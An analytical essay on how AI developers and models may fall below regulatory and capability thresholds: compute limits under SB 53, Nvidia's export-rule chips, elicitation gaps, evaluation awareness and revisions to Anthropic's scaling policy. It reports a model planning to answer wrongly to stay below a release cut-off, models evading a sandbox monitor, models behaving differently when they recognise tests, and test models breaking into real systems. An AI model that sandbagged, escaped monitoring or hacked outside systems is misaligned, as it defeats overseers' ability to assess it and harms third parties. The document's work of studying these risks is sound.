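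Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53, although the law's stated purpose is to track the frontier. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, had raised the opposite concern, that investment and faster computers would push more models over the threshold and bring more developers under the law.

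The 10²⁶ threshold has become less effective, but this is not evidence that Anthropic avoided it. A company deliberately staying below the threshold would have little reason to stop far short of it, and many of the models used "considerably less" compute than 10²⁶, according to Kaplan's article as quoted by backslashN. Anthropic also had little to gain from avoiding the threshold, because it already publishes a framework and reports on its models, and the European duties start at a tenth of the compute. The lower cost of training and running smaller models is a sufficient reason to build them.

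Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, crossed the threshold anyway. Nesov also gives an example of how better methods can weaken the threshold. If Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods that became available in 2026 cut the requirement to a third, a new model of the same ability would need only 10²⁶. Showing that a company deliberately avoided the threshold would require other evidence, such as a plan for a larger training run that the company reduced because of the law.

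California can change its thresholds only slowly. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament.

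California may also rely less on size thresholds. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

Measures other than computing power and revenue also have gaps. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies voluntarily set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might make models less safe.

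Companies could try to escape a cap on the compute they use to improve capabilities by relabelling that work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capabilities research that would still slow progress if companies did this. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

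### Chips built to fit an export rule

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, has openly built products to fit a published AI rule. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

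Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control". In 2023 it made a similar cut to its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Position under the rule in force at its launch |
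|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 limit on data exchange |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Below the 2022 limit on data exchange |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits on processing |

The slower connections did not prevent large training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the test for data exchange, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It added a test of the score per square millimetre of chip and a lower tier that began at 2,400 for many chips. The A800 and H800 were over the new limit. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its score per square millimetre was about 2.9, under the relevant limit of 3.2. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at training, but it had faster memory, which helps when a finished model generates text. The new rule did not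 limit memory speed.

Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would "control it the very next day". But Nvidia sold its H20 chip in China for more than a year before the government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, citing its memory speed and its connections to other chips. Nvidia said the decision would cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July 2025 the government changed course and told Nvidia it would grant licences.

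Nvidia almost certainly made these chips slower to stay below the threshold, because it already had better ones to sell and made the slower ones for a market where the rule applied. In doing so, it was complying with the law. A chip above the threshold could lose most of the Chinese market, whereas a developer that crosses SB 53's threshold can still sell its model. The case is therefore strong evidence that a company will design to a published number when billions of dollars depend on it, but weaker evidence about AI developers facing reporting duties.

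### Looking for bunching

Anyone could check where the H20 stood relative to the threshold from its published specifications. A similar check on AI models would require the training compute of each large model from before and after each law took effect. If developers were avoiding a law's threshold, there would be a cluster of models just below it and fewer just above it, and this pattern would appear only after lawmakers had chosen the threshold. If lawmakers later changed the threshold, the cluster should move with it.

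These figures are mostly private. SB 53 requires developers to include a model's release date, languages and intended uses in its transparency report, but not its compute. European developers must document compute and give the figure to the Commission on request, but they don't have to publish it.

Outside estimates are too rough to replace them. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov later revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which implies about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. The gap in the illustrative model is smaller, running only from T to 1.65T.

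No published study appears to have tested for bunching just below either threshold. Few companies train models near 10²⁶ operations, so even exact figures might not show whether developers avoided that threshold deliberately or fell below it by chance. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations offers a better test, because more developers can afford to train at that scale and compliance costs are larger relative to their budgets. The European Commission could run that test with the records it is entitled to request.

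## Scoring below a capability threshold

A developer can work out training compute from hardware records, but it has to test a model to learn whether the model can help someone develop a weapon. To keep the model below a capability threshold, the developer needs a rule-out, which is a finding that the model lacks this ability.

### From a low score to a missing ability

Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, because they can't let a model build a real weapon. They then try to get the model's best performance on those tasks and compare its score with a cut-off. If the score is lower, they infer that the model can't carry out the dangerous activity.

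A low score is reassuring only if the dangerous activity requires the skills being tested. Suppose a test measures how well a model finds errors in laboratory protocols. A low score is reassuring if every would-be weapon maker needs that help, but not if some of them could follow a protocol that already works. Biologists can judge fairly well which skills human attackers need, but this is harder to judge for a model acting on its own, because it might succeed by a method that no person would use.

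*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post from the project AI Lab Watch, suggests that developers whose models are far from a dangerous capability can use a strictly easier version of the test. A model that fails the easier version would also fail the full one, and the easier version gives an earlier warning. But if a test is harder than the dangerous activity, a model can fail it and still be dangerous.

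Even with suitable tasks, the reported score can differ from the model's real ability:

S = C − G + ε

S is the reported score, and C is the share of the tasks that the model could complete with the best available methods. G is the elicitation gap, the part of C that the testers failed to draw out. ε is the effect of luck on how well the model does on a particular set of tasks. Luck averages out over many tests, but G can't be negative, so scores tend to understate ability.

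Suppose a model completes 20 of 50 tasks, or 40%, and the cut-off is 50%. Because 50 tasks is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the model's true success rate could be above the cut-off. A model that could complete half of all such tasks would complete 20 or fewer about one time in ten. To bring the top of the interval below the cut-off, the developer would need 18 or fewer successes, or a longer test. With 80 successes in 200 tasks, which is also 40%, the interval ends at about 47%.

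None of this allows for G. If better tools would have added 10 points to the score, the model's real ability could be as high as 64%, and only a result of 13 or fewer out of 50 would support a rule-out. Testers can't calculate G statistically, so they estimate it by trying harder and seeing whether the score rises. A developer hoping for a low score has the least reason to do this work.

### Choices that lower the score

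A model that can run code and search the web usually does better than one that answers from memory. The software that gives a model tools and organizes its work is called "scaffolding". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing the most capable AI systems, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Agents with search or code execution are also becoming more useful for designing biological materials. A developer that tests a model without such tools may therefore miss abilities that a user with ordinary programming skills could bring out.

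The number of attempts can matter as much. If a model has a probability p of completing a task in one attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 40%, three attempts raise the success rate to 78%. There is no gain if the model always completes the same 40% of the tasks and never the rest. Testers also have to decide whether repeated attempts are realistic. A hacker can see at once whether an attack works and try again within seconds, whereas someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks and never learn which step went wrong.

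Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test score can make a refusal look the same as a failure. Some evaluators therefore test a "helpful-only" version that lacks this training. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused, which is not evidence about its ability. The helpful-only version tried, and its result is evidence that the model was well below the ability needed to run a campaign by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it is standard to test models' cybersecurity abilities without the safeguards that ship with the released versions. Such tests can be dangerous. In the four incidents Anthropic described, a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems.

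The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a UK AISI experiment that illustrates how much capability refusals can hide. The institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, while a monitoring program watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of the runs, which the institute left out of the calculation. If the institute had counted refusals as failures, the figure would have been about 16%, little different from that of earlier models.

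A developer can also choose when to test a model. A test of an early version may miss abilities that the model gains later in training, and a rushed test may miss abilities it already has. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers sometimes test models before release under severe time pressure. A developer can also exploit random variation in scores. If it ran a 50-task test on four equally capable versions of a model and reported only the lowest score, that score would on average understate the model's ability by about seven points.

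### How hard developers have tried

Developers have a strong incentive to use the best tools and allow many attempts on an ordinary benchmark, because a high score helps sell the model. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can instead bring stricter safeguards and a delayed release, so developers benefit from weak testing, which is also cheaper.

Companies in other industries have cheated on tests, both to raise a measured result and to lower one. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions smartphones with software that raises their performance during common benchmarks, and Volkswagen diesel cars that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode.

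The October 2024 review in which Anthropic admitted to weak elicitation is also evidence that the company was trying to improve it. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late because its teams were working on better elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushing work to meet deadlines, and began to track elicitation gaps systematically. However, a model can change more over the longer interval. Anthropic's first policy had required a safety margin to allow for such changes, but the company admitted that it couldn't predict the margin with confidence.

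Outside critics have found similar weaknesses since then. In June 2025, the post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results, many of which looked strong, meant their models were safe. It also argued that the companies underestimated their models' abilities through poor elicitation and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

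*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives two examples. OpenAI judged that its o3 model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that level. Of the four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported, o3 matched or beat human experts on three and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was nearing its limit. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but at least one of the tests behind this conclusion seemed to have drawn out substantially less than the model could do.

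Both models date from early 2025, and testing has changed since. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic relied more on exercises with human experts to decide whether the model had reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed from the public evidence that it probably had not. But they worried that the decision depended so heavily on a few experts' subjective judgments, and they suspected poor elicitation in one of the automated tests. Their strongest criticism was that Anthropic had not asked a third party to check the result.

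A similar exercise for Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it can be to find the cut-off. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's system card about teams that used the model to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was probably below the threshold but asks what higher number would have put it above.

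The system card also mentions "significant operational issues" that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. This is an elicitation gap, because a well-funded weapons programme could fix faulty tools and might then get more help from the model than the teams in the exercise did. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the problem, but readers cannot tell how many points the teams lost because of it.

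Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has placed less weight on yes-or-no rule-outs and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A rule-out no longer has to mean that a model is harmless. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but warned that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. After the finding for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still gave the general-release version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, so it had less to gain from a low score than the threshold alone would suggest.

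The best evidence of under-elicitation would be outsiders running the developer's own test on the same version of a model and getting a much higher score. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* refers to external evaluations that sometimes suggested stronger abilities than the companies' own, but well-documented comparisons are scarce. METR's findings on Mythos 5.1's ability to automate research were consistent with Anthropic's, but this is weak evidence that neither missed anything, because METR had ten days and relied mostly on information from Anthropic. Outsiders with so little time are more likely than the model's developers to miss an ability.

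These cases show that developers have sometimes under-elicited their models and have often explained their rule-outs poorly, but not that anyone did so to stay below a threshold.

### Training to a known test

When evaluators publish a test, its questions and answers can end up in later models' training data. This contamination usually raises scores, so on a test of dangerous ability it is more likely to cause a false alarm, which harms the developer, than a false rule-out. This concern led OpenAI to build a second test from recent software flaws before it judged Astra.

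A developer aiming for a low score would need to make the model fail the test's questions. WMDP, one of the best-known tests of hazardous knowledge, grew out of research on removing such knowledge from models. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, this origin may be why many of its items resemble science quiz questions more than practical laboratory work.

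Removing knowledge can make a model safer, so a lower score on WMDP may reflect a real improvement. The lower score is misleading if training suppressed only the answers to the published questions, or only the habit of answering in that format. If a model scores 30% on the published questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but 70% on new questions about the same subjects, it still has the knowledge. Testers can make this comparison only if they have questions the developer has never seen.

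No published study appears to have measured how much narrow suppression has lowered a developer's score on a test used to rule out a dangerous capability. The trend in public scores suggests that such suppression isn't common. Epoch AI found that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and now score clearly above them. If developers had been training their models to fail these tests, scores should have fallen or levelled off. But the trend is weak evidence about unpublished tests, and a developer has less reason to suppress a score that no longer decides which safeguards apply.

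Developers can also make models underperform selectively, on some subjects or in some settings but not in others.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model can also score too low because it recognizes the test and holds back. On December 2, 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, 凤凰网 reports.

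Such remarks were once rare. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of only 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chinese models have also changed, going from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Because these rates depend on the test, they are better evidence that awareness is increasing than of how fast it is increasing.

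A model's remarks about being tested are also an imperfect guide to whether it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Sol may have recognized fewer tests or just mentioned fewer of them. Researchers can look for recognition inside a model by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that such probes distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six models studied.

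Some tests are easier for models to recognize than others, so part of the problem lies with the evaluators. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well a model recognizes tests and how recognizable each test is.

Recognizing a test matters for a rule-out only if the model then performs worse, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but with "only modest behavioral effects".
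- Knecht and colleagues (2026), whose work *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes, found that reasoning models behaved much the same after stating that they were in a test.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.
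- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task to say that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.

Anthropic's own examination of Mythos 5.2 suggests that awareness of being tested increasingly affects its models' choices. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, the company found that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not report the direction or size of the changes.

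Almost all of this research concerns how models behave, such as whether they cheat or ignore a warning. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test makes an alignment assessment less reliable, but not necessarily a rule-out, which depends on whether the model tried its best. Kovařík and colleagues describe one case that concerns ability. Claude 3.7 was taking a biology test and had been given documents stating that a high score would prevent its release. In its reasoning, it planned to answer some questions wrongly to stay below 50%, but then guessed that the test might be about its ethics and gave the correct answers.

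The evaluators caught this because the model wrote its plan down, but checking what a model writes is becoming less dependable. In UK AISI's tests without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model managed only six-minute problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that help people monitor models were weakening faster than expected. A model that can work out an answer without writing anything could also decide to withhold it without writing that down, though no one has shown that a released model does this on tests of dangerous ability.

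If a model did hold back, its low score would not show that its developer had wanted it to. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid fast copying, so they measured the organisms' copying rate during certain test periods and selected against those that copied quickly. The surviving organisms copied themselves slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time. Selection on the test results was enough to produce this behavior, even though nobody had designed the organisms to cheat and they had no plan.

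A developer that repeatedly adjusts a model until it scores below a threshold could accidentally teach it to hold back on tests. The developer's response to signs of this problem is better evidence of its intent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. If a developer had similar evidence about a test of dangerous ability and still used the low score to avoid stricter safeguards, it would be designing around the threshold, even if it had never deliberately trained the model to hold back.

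## Judgement calls and revisions when a model nears the line

When a score falls close to a cut-off, or a test has become too easy to be informative, people have to decide which side of the threshold a model is on. Rating agencies similarly had software that produced a result and a committee that then chose the rating. Two finance researchers, John Griffin and Dragon Tang, used one agency's records to measure how far its committees departed from the software's results, and in which direction.

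### What rating committees added to the model

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each pool, they knew the worst loss that a AAA tranche had to withstand under the agency's model. If that loss was 40%, the model supported a AAA tranche worth 60% of the deal. They defined the "adjustment" as the gap between this share and the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

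On average, the model supported a AAA share of 63.4%, and the agency granted 75.5%. That 12.1-point difference is about $12 million on a $100 million deal. The agency adjusted upward in 84% of cases, and it adjusted most when the model's result was lowest. In the bottom fifth of deals by model result, the model supported 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 points, while in the top fifth it added almost nothing. By 2007 the average adjustment had grown to 18.2 points.

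The agencies said that their committees also considered matters outside the model, such as the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash. These factors explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. By July 2009, the agency had downgraded deals with larger adjustments more than the rest, and the pattern held after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of deal, its year and the agency's stated reasons. Their estimate implies that each extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by about 21%. If the adjustments had reflected real strengths, these deals should have held up at least as well as the rest.

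Some of the 12.1 points may have had a sound basis, because the arrangers' cash-flow simulations also counted surplus interest and other protections. Loan CDOs received an average adjustment of 16 points, twice that of CDOs holding mortgage and other asset-backed securities, but far fewer of their AAA tranches were later downgraded. The average adjustment is therefore an uncertain measure of leniency. However, Griffin and Tang found that, among 408 deals, those with the most room to spare in the cash-flow simulations tended to receive smaller adjustments, when they should have received the largest if the cash-flow results had justified them. The link between adjustments and later downgrades is better evidence of leniency than the average, because it also holds among loan CDOs alone.

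The agency departed from its published standards in another way. In the 2012 *Journal of Finance* version of their study, Griffin and Tang report that 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA. After that month, nearly all new deals met the AAA standard. The researchers found no announcement of a change, and the agency kept applying the looser standard to older deals. Allowing for both departures, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

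### Two teams using the same model

A committee might depart from a model because its members know things the model leaves out, so a better test of bias would compare people with the same tools and different incentives. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares two divisions of the agency that used the same model. The rating division dealt with the banks and helped bring in their business, while the surveillance division monitored the deals afterwards. The study covers 355 CDOs for which the surveillance division issued its first report within 180 days of the rating.

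The surveillance analysts assumed correlations that were 14.9% higher on average. They judged the pool's assets to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of deals and at least one notch better in only 9.9%. With their inputs, the loss that a AAA tranche had to withstand rose by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 32.5%. The increase was small, but many deals had so little margin that about one in five had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test on the surveillance team's figures.

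The surveillance team's figures also predicted downgrades better. The more its correlation estimate exceeded the rating team's, the further the AAA ratings later fell. Some of the gap in asset quality probably came from real deterioration, since it was wider when more time had passed between the two reports. But both gaps also appeared in pools that were already nearly complete when the agency rated them, and in deals from before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007. Greater skill on the surveillance team is unlikely to explain the gaps, because industry insiders generally thought the rating analysts were better paid and had more staff.

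Anthropic also divides this work. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report. Anthropic has not published the teams' estimates side by side, so outsiders cannot repeat Griffin and Tang's comparison.

### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

The decision on Opus 4.6 concerned Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". By then, Anthropic had largely run out of useful automated tests. On one suite of research tasks, only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out this ability, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. In another test, using experimental scaffolding, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert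 about 40 hours.

The tests used short, self-contained tasks, so passing them did not mean that the model could do a researcher's job, but Anthropic could no longer use the results to rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

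Anthropic contacted the five who had given the higher answers, partly because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card then gave the result as 0 out of 16.

Anthropic used this evidence again in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. In fact, after follow-up, 15 people thought the replacement less than 50% likely, and one had not answered.

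That wording matters because the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

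The form may also have encouraged low answers. Its title named the safety level at stake, its opening line explained that Anthropic would use the survey to rule that level in or out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work, as its own trials with software developers had suggested.

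The follow-up had a similar weakness. It checked only people who gave high answers, so if people on both sides had misunderstood the question, it could only lower the total. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was more suspicious and asked whether the company had in effect reminded them how important it was not to say yes. He also argued that even a 10% chance that the model had crossed the threshold should have stopped Anthropic from ruling it out. He quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the procedure was "totally against the spirit of the original RSP". Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose.

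METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. Anthropic did not have those months of experience when it made its decision in February. Its conclusion was probably correct, but the published evidence did not justify confidence in it at the time.

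Anthropic acknowledged much of this uncertainty. It called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold soon. It also had little to gain from finding that the model was below the threshold, because crossing AI R&D-4 would have required security that Anthropic said it already had and a written report arguing its case on the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had already promised to write these reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it considered its own assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the report on Opus 4.6 within days of the model's release.

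### Pressure to find a capability absent

The stakes were much higher at two other thresholds in the same policy, one for help to state weapons programmes and the other for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Declaring either threshold crossed could badly damage Anthropic, because the policy would then have required it to pause or slow down while its rivals continued. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the RSP, said in February 2026 that staff knew this, and that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

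Karnofsky's account is the most direct evidence that a published threshold can distort the work of the people who assess a model. It is credible partly because it is unflattering to his employer. But he also used it to argue for his new policy, which dropped the commitment to pause, so he had a reason to emphasize the old policy's harms. His statement that nobody made an unreasonable call is weaker evidence. The rating analysts in Griffin and Tang's study may have thought the same about each deal, and the bias became visible only when someone compared hundreds of them.

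Karnofsky thought the requirements created this pressure because the company had no plausible way to meet them in time. He contrasted them with an earlier goal of making models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The earlier goal was difficult but achievable, and he believed having it in a public policy led the company to do work it would otherwise have neglected. On this view, a threshold distorts judgement most when crossing it would require something a developer cannot or will not do.

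### Revising the thresholds

Anthropic has also changed the cut-offs. In one trial for Opus 4.6, biologists with doctorates used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, saying that this better represented the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. The change made a rule-out easier, since a group that averaged three failures would have triggered the old warning but not the new one. It made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose group averaged 6.6. Anthropic published both cut-offs and the result, so readers can verify this.

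Changes to the policy's wording are harder to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a log of revisions, several of which came shortly before the company had to apply the revised text.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests before building models at the current level | Thresholds do not come in neat levels | New safeguards in May |
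| May 14, 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard | The main threats did not depend on them | The standard took effect on May 22 |
| April 2, 2026 | Specified that "double the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | To state the original intent clearly | – |
| May 26, 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons | "To better track the threat model of concern" | Claude Opus 4.8 two days later, Claude Fable 5 two weeks later |
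| July 8, 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research | To capture the start of rapid self-improvement | A Risk Report on the models of July 15 |

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats it covered. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone compromised by a state. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3.

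Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained at the time that Anthropic had weakened its requirement just before having to meet it. Karnofsky's later account partly supports this. Some people at the company had believed that the standard required it to stop even technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic said publicly that the protection was unnecessary. Both explanations could be true, but only Karnofsky's explains why the company made the change that week, since it had revised the same policy six weeks earlier without extending the exclusion.

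The rewrite of February 24, 2026 had a larger effect on what counts as crossing a threshold. AI R&D-4 had been defined by the work of an entry-level researcher, and the rewrite replaced it with a much higher standard, which is now replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and that later models would probably cross the old threshold. Under the new wording, Anthropic could say that the more capable Claude Opus 5 was "not close" to replacing its research staff. The main duty attached to AI R&D-4 survived as a requirement that Anthropic report regularly on the risk of sabotage by misaligned models. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

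The July 8 revision settled another ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the full pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would otherwise have been, but the revised threshold would not be met. Anthropic argued that progress in such a case might continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The company nevertheless declared the threshold met later that year.

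### The biology threshold and Claude Fable 5

The May 26, 2026 revision is the most likely to have changed a result. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a website that tracks companies' terms, the earlier text focused on models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, throughout the design and deployment of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called this a clarification, but replacing a specialist seems considerably harder than helping a team that already has one.

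Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls the finding that Mythos 5 was below the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The model might have crossed the threshold as previously worded, because the company's warning about how much the model could help well-resourced attackers comes close to that wording.

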